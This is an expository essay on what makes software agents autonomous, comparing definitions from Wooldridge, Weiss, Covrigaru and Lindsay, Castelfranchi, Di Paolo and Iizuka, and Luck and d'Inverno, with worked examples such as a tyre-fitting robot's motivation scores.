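An agent sends another agent a request instead of calling its methods in this way, and the agent that receives the request decides whether to carry it out. Wooldridge's slogan for the difference is "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." The difference matters when different organisations build the parts of a system, because an action that suits one part may be against the interests of another. When a single team designs all the objects, it can assume that they share a common goal, so letting them call one another freely usually does no harm.

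ADTmag's *Objects and Agents* describes how General Motors treated the paint booths in a factory as agents. When a booth has nearly finished its current job, it checks the list of unpainted vehicles coming down the line and bids for one. It bids more for a vehicle that needs the colour it is already spraying. No central schedule assigns the vehicles, so if one booth breaks down, others take over its work.

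The same article places agents last in a sequence of ways to organise software. At each stage, the unit of software takes over something that was previously outside it.

| Unit of software | What determines its state? | What sets it running? |
|---|---|---|
| A complete program | The programmer | The system's operator |
| A subroutine | Values that the caller supplies | A call from elsewhere in the program |
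| An object | Its own methods | A message from outside |
| An agent | Its own code | Its own rules and goals, as well as messages and events |

ADTmag describes agents as objects that can say "No" as well as "Go". "Go" means starting an action without an outside call, and "No" means declining a request. These abilities correspond fairly well to the two halves of Weiss's second explanation, since a system that can act without intervention has the first, and one that controls its behaviour should have the second.

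The thermostat has only the first. It starts the air conditioner by itself, but it always complies when someone changes the target temperature. Wooldridge nevertheless says in his chapter that any control system can be viewed as an agent, and he includes the thermostat, though not as an intelligent agent. A year earlier, in a paper with Jennings and Sycara, he had counted thermostats as autonomous but not as agents. The thermostat is autonomous in both texts although it cannot refuse anything, so autonomy in Wooldridge's broadest sense cannot require the ability to refuse. That ability is a further kind of control, which matters when other systems make requests.

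These ideas are all easy to confuse. The spell checker can learn without being able to refuse a request, and a program can refuse requests by a fixed rule without learning anything. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) present the two ideas together. They give Russell and Norvig's criterion, with the conclusion that a system guided by its designer's prior decisions is not autonomous, and then add that an autonomous agent can always say "no".

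### Objects that refuse

A programmer can easily write an object that rejects requests. For example, an object representing a bank account can have a public withdrawal method, which other objects call and which pays out only if the balance covers the requested amount. If deciding whether to grant a request is what distinguishes an agent, this ordinary object seems to qualify.

Wooldridge anticipated the objection. He agrees that a programmer can build such a decision into a method and so give an object a stronger kind of autonomy, but replies that this autonomy is not part of the basic object-oriented model. The contrast is between two ways of designing software, so it doesn't rule out writing an agent with objects. ADTmag makes a similar point about ordinary practice, where an object's refusal counts as an error but an agent's is a normal reply.

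This answers the objection as it applies to the two models, but it doesn't settle whether the bank account is an agent. Wooldridge's contrast is more useful for asking where the decision about a particular action is made. The caller determines when the account runs its withdrawal method and checks the balance, but the method determines whether any money leaves. One therefore has to specify the action before asking what controls it.

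Refusals are also poor evidence by themselves. In the book's glossary, Weiss defines benevolence as the assumption that an agent always does, or tries to do, what others ask of it. A benevolent agent might go for years without refusing a request, so from outside it could look just like an object. The difference would appear if two requests conflicted, because the agent would have to choose between them, whereas a simple object would run both methods in the order they were called.

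Unpredictability is not a good sign of control either. ADTmag treats it as one aspect of autonomy because observers often cannot tell which vehicle a paint booth will take or which gift a shopping program will choose. But a bank account that tossed a coin before each withdrawal would be hard to predict without having any more control over its payments. The paint booth, by contrast, could follow a bidding formula that its engineers understand completely, and the choice would still be made in the booth.

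### Learning rules are programs too

The experience criterion faces a parallel objection, which is that someone programmed the learning. Wooldridge's notation helps to show what the programmer did and didn't fix. Let I be the set of internal states that a system can be in. A system with memory then consists of two functions:

next : I × P → I

action : I → A

The function "next" updates the internal state after each new percept, and "action" chooses an action based on that state. For the learning vacuum cleaner, "next" might keep a count of the dirt found in each room, and "action" might send the machine to the room with the highest count. The programmer wrote both functions and neither changes, so in that sense the vacuum cleaner follows a fixed program as strictly as the thermostat does.

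The objection is correct, but it doesn't remove the difference. The programmer decided how the machine would learn when writing the code, but didn't write the counts, which depend on a house the programmer has never seen. The machine itself decides whether to go to the kitchen first, and any explanation of that decision has to include what happened in that kitchen. Anyone could check this by running identical code in two houses and comparing what the machines do.

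Russell and Norvig's discussion of lookup tables supports this way of locating decisions. They imagine a designer who lists every possible sequence of percepts and the right action for each. For chess the table would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could build it. Russell and Norvig say that an agent driven by such a table has no autonomy at all, because the calculation of the best actions is entirely built in. If a table matched the vacuum cleaner's choices in every possible house, the two would behave identically, so the difference in autonomy could only come from where the calculation took place.

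Weiss returned to the contrast with conventional software five years after the textbook. In the preface to *Agents and Computational Autonomy* (2004), a collection of workshop papers, Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiss describe an autonomous agent as having a choice of actions and being able, at least to some extent, to decide and act under its own control. They say that approaches such as object orientation aim at systems whose behaviour is fully determined and controlled by external units, such as the programmer during design and the user while the system runs.

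Taken literally, the phrase "fully determined" makes an awkward distinction between autonomous programs and others. A deterministic agent's behaviour follows from its code and inputs, all of which come from outside it. If that makes its behaviour fully determined, no deterministic program is autonomous. Otherwise, it is unclear why the bank account should count as fully determined, since its answer depends on a balance that may be unknown to both the programmer and the person making the withdrawal.

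An earlier paper, *A Schema for Specifying Computational Autonomy* (Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiß, 2002), suggests a more helpful reading. It proposes a way to specify agents through roles, norms and sanctions, and points out that some environments are too unpredictable for anyone to write down in advance everything the software should do. Autonomous software therefore has to behave acceptably in situations that nobody could foresee at design time. On this reading, the programmer determines the behaviour of the bank account and the thermostat, having considered both possible cases for each and written a response to them. The maker of a system that has to deal with strangers' software on an open network cannot cover the possible cases so completely.

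Whether someone foresaw a situation is a matter of degree, however, and depends on how the situation is described. The vacuum cleaner's designer didn't foresee this kitchen but did foresee that some rooms would be dirtier than others. Locating decisions in the program also has a drawback, because the idea applies to very simple programs. The thermostat's designer doesn't know what the temperature will be at noon tomorrow, and Wooldridge describes the device as having an "extremely simple" decision-making component. The location of a decision distinguishes a system that acts for itself from one that waits to be called, but it doesn't distinguish a rich decision from a trivial one.

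### A guideline for designers

After explaining his terms, Weiss says that there is no universally accepted definition of agency, and that his explanations show only how people in the field generally understand it. He thinks the concept of an intelligent, interacting agent is perhaps best viewed as a guideline for designing and analysing systems, rather than a precise criterion that always settles whether something is an agent.

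This is a reasonable position for the editor of a textbook. The advice to let each program decide which requests to grant helps a designer who is building a market for software from competing companies, whether or not the bank account is "really" an agent. But a guideline cannot settle a dispute about a particular program, and Weiss's also comes with two explanations that lead to different designs. Someone who follows the experience criterion will add learning to the reactor controller, while someone who follows the control criterion may have good reason not to.

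In *Autonomous Software*, a later handbook chapter, Weiss and Michael Rovatsos argue that autonomous software will not be widely accepted without a notion of autonomy, as a property of software, that is clear enough to base exact specifications on.

Such a specification would have to state whose objectives limit the agent's choices. The publisher's description of the second edition of Weiss's textbook says that agents control their behaviour "within the frame of their objectives". The web page for Wooldridge's textbook, *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems* (2009), describes agents as controlling their behaviour to further their own goals. His lecture slides for the book, however, describe an agent as acting on behalf of its user or owner and working out for itself how to satisfy its design objectives.

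Software that sells goods for a company fits both descriptions. It can turn down a buyer's offer, so to the buyer it looks like a party with its own interests. But it turns down low offers because the company told it to get a good price, and if the company lowers the minimum price, the software applies the new minimum. It has control over its behaviour in relation to the buyer, but very little in relation to its owner.

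## When are a system's goals its own?

When a company uses a program to sell goods, getting a good price is the program's goal in the sense that it explains which offers the program refuses. In another sense the goal is the company's, and the program only serves it. Franklin and Graesser require an autonomous agent to pursue its own agenda, so anyone applying their definition has to decide what makes an agenda the agent's own.

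The least demanding answer is that a goal is a system's own if it guides what the system does, wherever the goal came from. Some researchers also require the system to choose among several goals, or to take on other people's goals only for reasons it already has. The most demanding answers require a system's goals to arise from its work to keep itself in existence, or from laws it makes for itself.

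### Goals that guide behaviour

Franklin and Graesser give the least demanding answer, since they count goals that a programmer installed as the agent's own. They also quote a definition from Smith, Cypher and Spohrer's 1994 paper on *KidSim*, an Apple tool kit that let children build simulated worlds. Smith and colleagues say that persistence distinguishes agents from subroutines, because agents have "their own ideas about how to accomplish tasks, their own agendas".

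One agent in KidSim is a monkey in a jungle. To teach it to jump over rocks, a child places it next to a rock, then drags it to the square above the rock and on to the square on the far side. KidSim records this as a rule, and the monkey will jump whenever it meets the same situation. The child can also limit the rule to rocks no more than twice the monkey's height. A monkey of height 60 will then jump a rock of height 70 but not one of height 130.

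The child wrote the monkey's entire agenda. It is the monkey's "own" only in that the monkey keeps its rules and follows them for as long as the simulation runs, whereas a subroutine does a job for whatever code calls it. The monkey may not even have a goal, because its rule specifies what to do beside a rock but nothing in the monkey represents being on the other side. If the jump were blocked, the monkey would not look for a way round unless the child had added a rule for that.

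The weak reading still excludes some systems. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, argue that a system with knowledge but no built-in goals can only react to goals that someone else sets, and that those goals belong to whoever set them. A database that answers queries seems to be such a system, because only the user has a reason for asking. A thermostat, by contrast, will go on cooling the room to 22°C even if the person who set it leaves the house and forgets about it.

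It is also easy to check whether a goal guides a system in this sense. But on this reading, calling an agenda the system's "own" adds very little. If the person comes home and turns the dial to 25°C, that immediately becomes the thermostat's own target, just as much as the old one was.

### Choosing among several goals

Covrigaru and Lindsay, of the University of Michigan, ask why people readily call a dog intelligent but not a computer that plays excellent chess. They conclude that the computer lacks autonomy because its goal, winning, is the wrong kind of goal. They do not attribute the difference to predictability, since they assume that dogs and computers both obey deterministic laws.

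They adapt a definition of a goal from the computer scientist Allen Newell. Let S be the set of states that a system and its surroundings could be in. A goal is a pair

G = {s_c, S_f}, where s_c ∈ S, S_f ⊆ S and s_c ∉ S_f

Here s_c is the current state and S_f is the set of final states, any of which would achieve the goal. The system tries to get from s_c into S_f, and the goal ends when it succeeds. For the chess computer, S_f contains the positions in which it has won.

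Covrigaru and Lindsay then compare five pairs of goal types and ask which differences matter for autonomy.

| Types of goal | What matters for autonomy? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in, or acquired after the system starts | Neither | The Unix operating system acquires a goal whenever a user starts a process, and most people would not call it autonomous |
| Created outside the system, or within it | Neither | A program could generate goals at random |
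| Single or multiple | Multiple | A system with one goal has nothing to choose between |
| Subgoals or top-level goals | Top-level | Any problem-solving program chooses among subgoals |
| Achievable or homeostatic | Homeostatic | A system needs goals of this kind to keep going over time |

Covrigaru and Lindsay use dirty dishes to explain the difference between achievable and homeostatic goals. A mother asks her son Mark to wash the dishes in the sink. His goal is achievable because it ends when the dishes are clean. A butler tells a maid to make sure that there are always clean dishes in the cabinets. Her goal is homeostatic because it never ends, and she has to act on it again whenever the clean dishes run out. This goal does not fit the formula, because the maid still has it when the cabinets are full and she is already in a final state (s_c ∈ S_f). Covrigaru and Lindsay suggest marking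 some final states as borderline, so that she starts washing before the last plate is gone, but they admit that this is only a patch.

The first two rows of the table matter most for ownership. Covrigaru and Lindsay warn against confusing a system's own goals with new ones. Someone who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision even if both goals existed beforehand. They also argue that a deterministic system can get a new goal only from outside or as a subgoal of a goal it already has, so all of its goals depend in some way on its initial structure. If owning a goal required that it not depend on this structure, no deterministic system, including every human on their assumptions, could own a goal.

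They end with ten criteria. A goal-directed system will seem autonomous to the degree that:

1. it selects which top-level goal to work on at any time;
2. it exists for much longer than it needs to achieve a goal;
3. it remains viable as its environment varies;
4. some of its goals are homeostatic;
5. it always has goals that it is still trying to achieve;
6. it interacts with its environment by processing information;
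7. it has a variety of complex responses, including fluid, adaptive movements;
8. it pays attention to some stimuli and not others;
9. no outside agent needs to control any of its functions, actions or decisions fully; and
10. it needs no further programming once it has started.

A thermostat meets several of these criteria fairly well. It has a homeostatic goal, it keeps operating after any one spell of cooling ends, and nobody has to reprogram it. But it has only one goal, so it cannot select among goals. This gives Covrigaru and Lindsay a reason to rank it low, and the weak reading does not provide that reason.

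But we could easily give the device a second goal by having it also control a dehumidifier. It cools the room if the room is too warm, and otherwise dries the air if the air is too damp. Neither goal is a subgoal of the other, so the device now selects between two top-level goals. Covrigaru and Lindsay could reply that it still scores poorly on other criteria, such as the variety of its responses. But if following a fixed order of priority counts as selecting, then even a very simple device can select between goals. If it doesn't count, we need an account of what selecting involves, which the ten criteria do not provide.

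It can also be hard to say how many top-level goals a system has. Someone who thinks people ultimately want only happiness will treat friendship and food as subgoals and conclude that a person has only one top-level goal, like the chess computer. Someone else will count dozens of independent goals in the same person. Covrigaru and Lindsay can accept this disagreement because they regard autonomy as a property of how an observer describes a system, but this also means that their criteria cannot settle it.

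Some of the criteria are better evidence of how a machine appears to people than of whether its goals are its own. Covrigaru and Lindsay suspect that a chess robot with a deft hand would make sceptics hesitate, while one that moved the pieces with jerky pulleys and gears would not. They are probably right, but a better hand does not make winning any more the robot's own goal.

### Taking on someone else's goal

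Castelfranchi (2011) treats autonomy as a relation. One agent is autonomous from another for a particular goal in a particular context, and it may not be autonomous from a third party or for a different goal. He also separates executive autonomy from goal autonomy. A drone that works out its own route to the coordinates its operator gives it has executive autonomy. An agent with goals of its own has goal autonomy, which Castelfranchi considers the complete form of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* makes a similar distinction: freedom concerns the ability to act, and autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act.

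An agent with goal autonomy can still do things for others, as long as it has a reason of its own. Suppose a baker's delivery robot has two standing goals: to deliver bread on time and to keep its battery charged. The florist next door asks it to take some flowers to a customer.

A robot with only executive autonomy would agree to deliver the florist's flowers because someone asked, and then choose a route. A robot with goal autonomy would come to believe that the florist wants the flowers delivered, but would help only if it concluded that helping served one of its existing goals. It would take the flowers if the florist offered the use of her charging point and the customer lived near the bread route, but refuse if she offered nothing.

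*Bounded autonomy* (2007) summarises how Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi define goal adoption. Agent x has adopted agent y's goal if x wants y to achieve it for as long as x believes y wants to achieve it. If the customer cancels the order and the florist no longer wants the flowers delivered, the robot should therefore drop the goal, even halfway through the delivery. The robot also loses its reason to help if the charging point breaks down, whereas an obedient robot would carry on. The two robots might behave identically on an ordinary day, so telling them apart requires changing the reasons for helping and observing how each robot responds.

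An agent with goal autonomy can be unselfish. A robot with a standing goal that the neighbours' businesses do well would carry the flowers without getting anything in return, and would still be acting for a reason of its own.

The florist can influence the robot only by changing its beliefs. Castelfranchi describes a "double filter" against influence, in which an agent controls both what it believes and which goals it takes on. The offer of a charge can give the robot a reason to carry the flowers, but it can't be offered a reason of that kind to believe that the road is clear. A convincing lie can still pass both filters. If the florist falsely says that her charging point works, the robot may carry the flowers for its own reasons, make no mistake in its reasoning, and get no charge. *Bounded autonomy* notes more generally that one agent can get another to adopt a goal that is not in the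 second agent's interest.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) observe in *Founding Autonomy* that acting within a group or organisation limits an agent's autonomy but may also increase it by giving the agent powers and resources. The delivery robot comes to rely on the florist for electricity, but it can travel further than before.

Franklin and Graesser's imaginary agent, whose only drive is to do what George tells it, is a problem for this account. Whenever George gives an order, the agent adopts his goal because doing so serves a goal it already has. It fully meets the condition on goal adoption, even though it seems completely obedient. The condition explains how a goal can become an agent's own if the agent already has goals of its own, but not what makes those earlier goals its own. Appealing to still more basic goals raises the same question about them.

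The chain has to end in goals that the agent simply has. Castelfranchi's list of where goals come from begins with inborn ones, and Luck and d'Inverno end the chain in motivations, the standing desires from which a system generates its goals. The delivery robot's chain ends with the baker, who chose its two standing goals, so the robot is autonomous from the florist but not from the baker. Castelfranchi's relational account captures this difference but leaves open whether the robot's standing goals are its own.

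### Goals that keep a system in existence

One way to end the chain is to look for goals that a system has because of what it is. Living things are the obvious candidates. A bacterium that swims towards glucose gets the food that keeps it alive, so we can explain who benefits without mentioning a designer or user. Kauffman (2003), in *Molecular autonomous agents*, uses this example of a physical system that acts on its own behalf. He tentatively defines an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle. A work cycle uses energy to do work and then returns to its starting point so that it can repeat, as an engine does.

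This excludes the thermostat and the payroll program, since neither can reproduce. Read strictly, it also excludes mules, which are sterile, and it seems odd to say that a mule can't act on its own behalf for that reason. Other biological accounts require a system to maintain itself but not to reproduce. Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, explores a biologically inspired definition and links intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its self-maintenance.

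Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, offer a more exact definition. An autonomous system consists of several processes that "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions". Part of what they mean by identity is operational closure, which we can state in symbols that they do not use. Let N be the set of processes in the system, and write p → q if process p is one of the conditions that make process q possible. The system is operationally closed if

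for every q in N, there is another process p in N such that p → q

Each process in the network depends on at least one of the others, though it may also need outside conditions. The processes also mark the system off from its surroundings, since the system consists of the processes in this network. "Precarious" means the processes would tend to run down without the network, even if physical conditions were otherwise the same.

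In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. If either fails, the other soon fails too. By contrast, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on, but the air conditioner does nothing to maintain the thermostat. If someone removed the air conditioner, the thermostat would work just as well a year later.

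Robots that recharge themselves are harder to classify. *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (Steels, 1995) describes battery-powered robots, built from Lego and electronics, that can recharge by sliding into a charging station. Driving gets a robot to the station and charging lets it drive further, so each process helps to sustain the other. Both would eventually stop if the robot never charged, so the robot seems to meet much of Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition.

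Di Paolo and Iizuka would not accept a robot that recharges itself as autonomous, because they cite "self-recharging" as one of the loose senses in which roboticists use the word. The most natural reason is that the robot recharges its battery but does not make its own body. If it fails to reach the station, its motors and bricks remain intact and someone can charge it a week later, whereas an animal that starves to death cannot be revived. The robot illustrates why, as Di Paolo and Iizuka acknowledge, their definition may need refining to take better account of physical self-construction.

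Hunger strikes also pose a difficulty for theories that tie every goal to survival. The striker's goal is surely her own, but pursuing it undermines her self-maintenance. Such a theory must either explain how the strike indirectly preserves her or give up that claim. Di Paolo and Iizuka's account can accommodate the case more easily than a theory of pure metabolism, because it allows that patterns of behaviour and social interaction can also form self-sustaining identities. She may be preserving herself as a campaigner while she harms herself as an organism. But counting such identities makes it harder to say in advance which goals are a system's own.

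### Making one's own laws

In *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, Tim Smithers distinguishes systems that regulate themselves from systems that make their own laws, and argues that the robots built by 1997 did not make their own laws. A thermostat is a clear case of self-regulation, since it keeps to a target it did not set.

Smithers also thinks that robots will need to make their own laws to cope with the world. The world's large-scale structure is fairly stable, but its details vary unpredictably, so a robot will often meet situations it has never experienced. This is a good argument for flexibility, but less clearly one for self-legislation. The learning vacuum cleaner copes with an unfamiliar kitchen even though its rule for learning is fixed.

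Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that if someone else fully specified what a machine is, it will eventually reach a limit on how far it can change, even if it has many ways of changing its behaviour. That limit will come from its design. They allow a system to have limits, but require that these result partly from its own activity.

The Greek city-states, to which the word "autonomous" first applied, suggest a different view. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), a city had autonomy if it had the authority to enact its own laws and manage its own affairs, independently of any foreign power. If a city copied its harbour law word for word from a neighbour, the law would still be the city's own, because the city had enacted it and could repeal it. A law imposed by the neighbour would not be the city's own, even if the city's lawyers had written it. In politics, at least, whether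 a law is a city's own depends on who has authority over it, not on who wrote it.

### Whether an artefact could qualify

If a goal belongs to any system that it guides, a thermostat has its own agenda, and requiring a system to have its own agenda excludes very little. If a system's goals must come from its self-maintenance or its own laws, the requirement may exclude everything anyone has ever built. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that when a designer constructs a system from outside and does not let it constitute itself, the designer sets its goals, which remain extrinsic to it.

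One response is to accept that artefacts do not choose their goals and to require a weaker form of autonomy. Idskes (2016), in *A model of autonomy for artificial agents*, argues that because humans determine the goals of artificial agents, the agents need not make and follow their own moral laws, but mainly need to be able to decide for themselves how to reach those goals. Idskes adds that some of these decisions must be moral ones, since they affect people. On this view, a care robot could face a moral choice about how to help a patient without having chosen to help patients. This executive autonomy is probably all that most people want from a machine, since a delivery robot that might decide not to deliver would be of little use.

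Di Paolo and Iizuka resist the dilemma by denying that artificial autonomy is a contradiction. They argue that a designer could create the right materials and conditions and let an autonomous system form itself. They also think a machine might achieve self-determination in its behaviour without having a metabolism.

That leaves artificial autonomy possible in principle, but they say that neither of their own two models comes close to being autonomous in their strong sense. They use the first, a simulated agent that gives itself instructions, mainly to show what goes wrong when a modeller treats autonomy as one more function to add. In the second, the agent's preferences emerge as its internal dynamics adapt to keep themselves stable. The strong sense also excludes the thermostat, the payroll program and both spell checkers.

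### The outside origin of human drives

The obvious reply to anyone who dismisses a machine's goals because a designer installed them is that people did not choose their basic drives either. Evolution gave us hunger and fear, and parents and teachers gave us many of our ambitions. We can set out the argument as follows:

1. If a goal came from outside a system, it is not the system's own.
2. Every human goal came from outside, or developed from drives and experiences that did.
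3. So no human goal is a person's own.

Almost nobody accepts the conclusion, and it seems better to give up the first premise than to revise it. Covrigaru and Lindsay's analysis of new goals supports giving it up. If the premise instead said that a goal is one's own when it developed inside the system, even from outside materials, it would also count the subgoals that a chess program generates while it searches for a move. Even Di Paolo and Iizuka, who set a very demanding standard for autonomy, conclude that it is not a matter of external or internal determination.

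The reply shows only that an outside origin does not by itself prevent the thermostat's goal from being its own. The goal may still not be its own because of some other difference between a thermostat and a person.

Origin is also a matter of degree. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, asks how far a system generated the mechanisms that control it, and how far someone else imposed them. She discusses Boids, simulated birds that follow three rules. Each bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches the average velocity of its neighbours and moves towards the middle of the birds around it. A programmer wrote these rules but none about flocks. The birds still form a flock, which divides around obstacles and rejoins on the other side. The example shows that a designer's responsibility for a system's behaviour can be indirect, though it isn't a case of goal ownership, because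 flocking isn't a goal of any of the birds.

Another possible difference is that somebody can still change the machine's goal. A householder can give a thermostat a new target by turning the dial, whereas evolution does not adjust a particular person's hunger, and other people usually have to persuade her to change what she wants. This difference matters a great deal in practice, but it probably does not determine whether a goal is the system's own. If someone invented a device that could rewrite desires, a woman's love of music would be less secure, but the invention alone would not stop it being hers.

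Boden also asks how far a system can reflect on what directs it and change that direction in light of wider concerns. Suppose a hypnotist gives a man a craving to collect stamps. The craving might not seem to be really his at first, because of where it came from. If he then finds out about the hypnosis, thinks it over and decides that he likes stamps and will keep collecting them, the craving now seems to be his, although its origin is the same. He has considered it and could have tried to get rid of it, which a thermostat cannot do with its target. Reflection cannot be necessary for every goal, though, because a dog's hunger is its own even though the dog doesn't reflect on it.

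## Luck and d'Inverno: autonomy as generating one's own goals

Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, two computer scientists working in Britain, define autonomy as the ability to generate one's own goals, as a hungry dog does when it looks for food without being told to. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995), they state the definition in Z, a notation that software engineers use to specify programs in terms of sets. Checking whether a particular set is empty leaves less room for disagreement than deciding what "control" or "own agenda" means.

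In *Structuring a Z Specification to Provide a Formal Framework*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) also distinguish autonomous agents, which follow their own agendas, from other agents, which function under another agent's control.

### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno start by defining four terms. An attribute is a feature that someone could in principle perceive, such as being blue. An action is an event that changes the state of the environment. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, which they represent as a set of attributes. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead an agent to form new goals or take on someone else's. It also affects how the agent pursues those goals.

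The first version of the hierarchy had three levels: objects, agents and autonomous agents. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) adds entities at the bottom and gives a compact definition of each level. In its notation, "goals : ℙ Goal" means that "goals" is a set of goals, { } is the empty set, and the vertical bar introduces a condition that must hold.

Entity == [attributes : ℙ Attribute; capableof : ℙ Action; goals : ℙ Goal; motivations : ℙ Motivation | attributes ≠ { }]

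An entity is anything with at least one attribute. Its other three sets may be empty.

Object == [Entity | capableof ≠ { }]

An object is an entity that can do something, in a very broad sense of "do". A coffee cup can hold liquid, and a robot without a power supply can still weigh things down.

Agent == [Object | goals ≠ { }]

An agent is an object with at least one goal, which may be somebody else's.

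AutonomousAgent == [Agent | motivations ≠ { }]

An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

None of these conditions requires sensing. A cup perceives nothing but can still be an agent, so this use of the word is much wider than Franklin and Graesser's.

### How a cup becomes an agent

Franklin and Graesser based their definition of an agent on acting. Luck and d'Inverno require an agent to act for someone, so in their account an object becomes an agent when it serves somebody's purpose.

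Their main example is a cup. While it sits unused on a table, it is only an object. If someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. If she later turns it upside down on a stack of papers, it becomes her agent for holding them down. When she no longer needs it for anything, it is only an object again. Luck and d'Inverno say only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it wants to hold coffee.

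People may disagree about whether a particular cup is an agent. Suppose a waiter sees a half-full cup of lemon tea on a customer's table. He will regard the cup as the customer's agent and leave it there if he thinks she is still drinking it, but will regard it as an object and clear it away if he thinks it belonged to someone who has left. In *Creativity through Autonomy and Interaction*, d'Inverno and Luck (2012) defend the example by arguing that it is useful to know who is using a thing, even if the thing computes nothing.

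This is a reasonable defence, but it means that "agent" no longer separates some programs from others. The payroll program is an agent whenever an employer uses it to pay people, and so is the pencil that the clerk uses to check the figures. Luck and d'Inverno accept that ordinary programs are agents in this sense, but say that they lack motivations of their own. They consider programmers autonomous because programmers weigh considerations such as cost and simplicity and can change their own goals. Franklin and Graesser wanted to use "agent" to distinguish some programs from others, but in this account only autonomy can do that.

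### Where the chain of goals ends

If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain of goals would never end. When the payroll program prints payslips, the printer gets its goal from the program, the program gets its goal from the clerk, and the clerk perhaps gets it from the employer. Some agent must have started the chain by generating its own goal. Luck and d'Inverno introduce motivations to explain how an agent can do this.

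Luck and d'Inverno call motivations "non-derivative", meaning that an agent does not derive them from any further goal. Greed, for example, doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about, but it may be someone's reason for forming the goal of robbing a bank.

Motivations also affect how an agent pursues a goal. d'Inverno and Luck imagine someone who wants to cross a river. Normally she would look for a bridge or a boat, but with a wild animal chasing her she might jump in and swim. The goal is the same, but fear makes her willing to put up with the cold water.

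Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous machine is a robot that fits tyres to cars. It has motivations that they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Achievement leads it to fit tyres, hunger leads it to recharge when its power is low, and self-preservation leads it to pause when it might overheat.

### How motivations produce goals

In a simple version of the model, each motivation is a triple

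⟨m, v, b⟩

where m is the kind of motivation, v is a number for its strength, and b records whether that strength is fixed. An agent might act on a motivation once its strength passes a threshold, or act on whichever motivation is strongest.

The full specification is more general. Each autonomous agent has a library of goals that it knows about. It gives every set of goals in the library a score, which represents how much achieving those goals would satisfy its motivations, given the goals it already has. It then adds a set that scores at least as well as every other. If gs is that set, and the dash marks the agent's goals after the change,

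goals′ = goals ∪ gs

An agent drops goals in a similar way. It scores the effect of giving up each set of goals and removes a set with the highest score:

goals′ = goals \ gs

The specification requires these scores but gives no method for calculating them. *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) also does not specify how motivations change in response to the environment. *Towards a Motivation-Based Approach for Evaluating Goals* (Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno, 2003) fills in one detail with a measure of how close a state is to a goal, which an agent can use to judge the extent to which each state would satisfy that goal.

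This illustration uses invented numbers and a simple scoring rule. A tyre-fitting robot has two motivations, achievement and hunger. Achievement falls as the robot fits tyres and rises while cars are waiting. Hunger rises as the battery runs down. The goal of fitting tyres serves achievement, and the goal of recharging serves hunger. Adding a goal scores the current strength of the motivation it serves. The robot can't fit tyres and recharge at once, so adding both goals, or adding one while it still has the other, scores −1. Dropping a goal scores the strength of the other motivation minus the strength of the one the goal serves.

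| Time | Achievement | Hunger | Current goal | Score for dropping it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 6 | 2 | Neither | None | The robot generates the goal of fitting tyres |
| 10:00 | 5 | 4 | Fit tyres | 4 − 5 = −1 | It keeps its goal |
| 12:00 | 4 | 7 | Fit tyres | 7 − 4 = 3 | It drops its goal and generates the goal of recharging |
| 13:00 | 5 | 1 | Recharge | 5 − 1 = 4 | It drops its goal and goes back to fitting tyres |

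At noon, the triple for hunger is ⟨hunger, 7, False⟩, where "False" means that the strength can vary. Keeping all its goals scores 0 and dropping the tyre goal scores 3, so the robot drops the tyre goal. It then compares the options for adding goals. Adding none scores 0, restoring the tyre goal scores 4, recharging scores 7 and adding both scores −1, so it adds the goal of recharging.

The robot needs a third goal that it keeps all day, such as avoiding collisions. Otherwise it would have no goals for a moment at noon, and the definitions would class it as an object until it generated another. This seems to be an unintended result of the notation, since Luck and d'Inverno describe autonomous agents as permanent and other agents as transient. They could fix it by letting an autonomous agent have motivations without any current goals.

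### How goals pass from one agent to another

An agent that generates a goal often needs help to achieve it. Luck and d'Inverno call an agent without motivations a server agent, and they describe how someone might get one to serve a new goal. Suppose Anne is using a cup as a paperweight and Bill wants it for his tea. He could try to drink from it while it holds down her papers, ask her to release it, or take it and risk an argument. In each case, Anne is the only one he might have to persuade, because the cup has no motivations.

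If Anne wants help with moving a table, however, she has to persuade Bill, who is autonomous and may refuse. Luck and d'Inverno say that he will help only if it is to his "motivational advantage". Their formula is stricter than this suggests, because it allows him to adopt Anne's goal only if no other set of goals in his library scores higher. If helping would do him some good but reading the newspaper would do him more, he will not help. He may also drop Anne's goal after adopting it, for example if she takes away something he is using.

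Anne could also use Bill without his agreement. Luck and d'Inverno imagine her incapacitating him and laying him by the door to keep out the draught. He would then serve her goal as a cup would, but they do not call this cooperation, because he never took on the goal.

### Autonomy as present or absent

Covrigaru and Lindsay treated autonomy as a matter of degree. Luck and d'Inverno reply that it "either exists or it does not". In a later book chapter, *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe explain why by comparing autonomy with independence. Some researchers, such as Barber and Martin, measure an agent's autonomy by its share in making decisions. Luck and colleagues agree that this is useful in practice but think it measures independence rather than autonomy.

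Their main reason is that an agent can depend on others without getting its goals from them. Anne cannot move the table alone, but the goal of moving it is still her own. An agent can even decide to let somebody else make its decisions. A patient who follows her doctor's instructions gives up some independence, but she may do so because she wants to get well.

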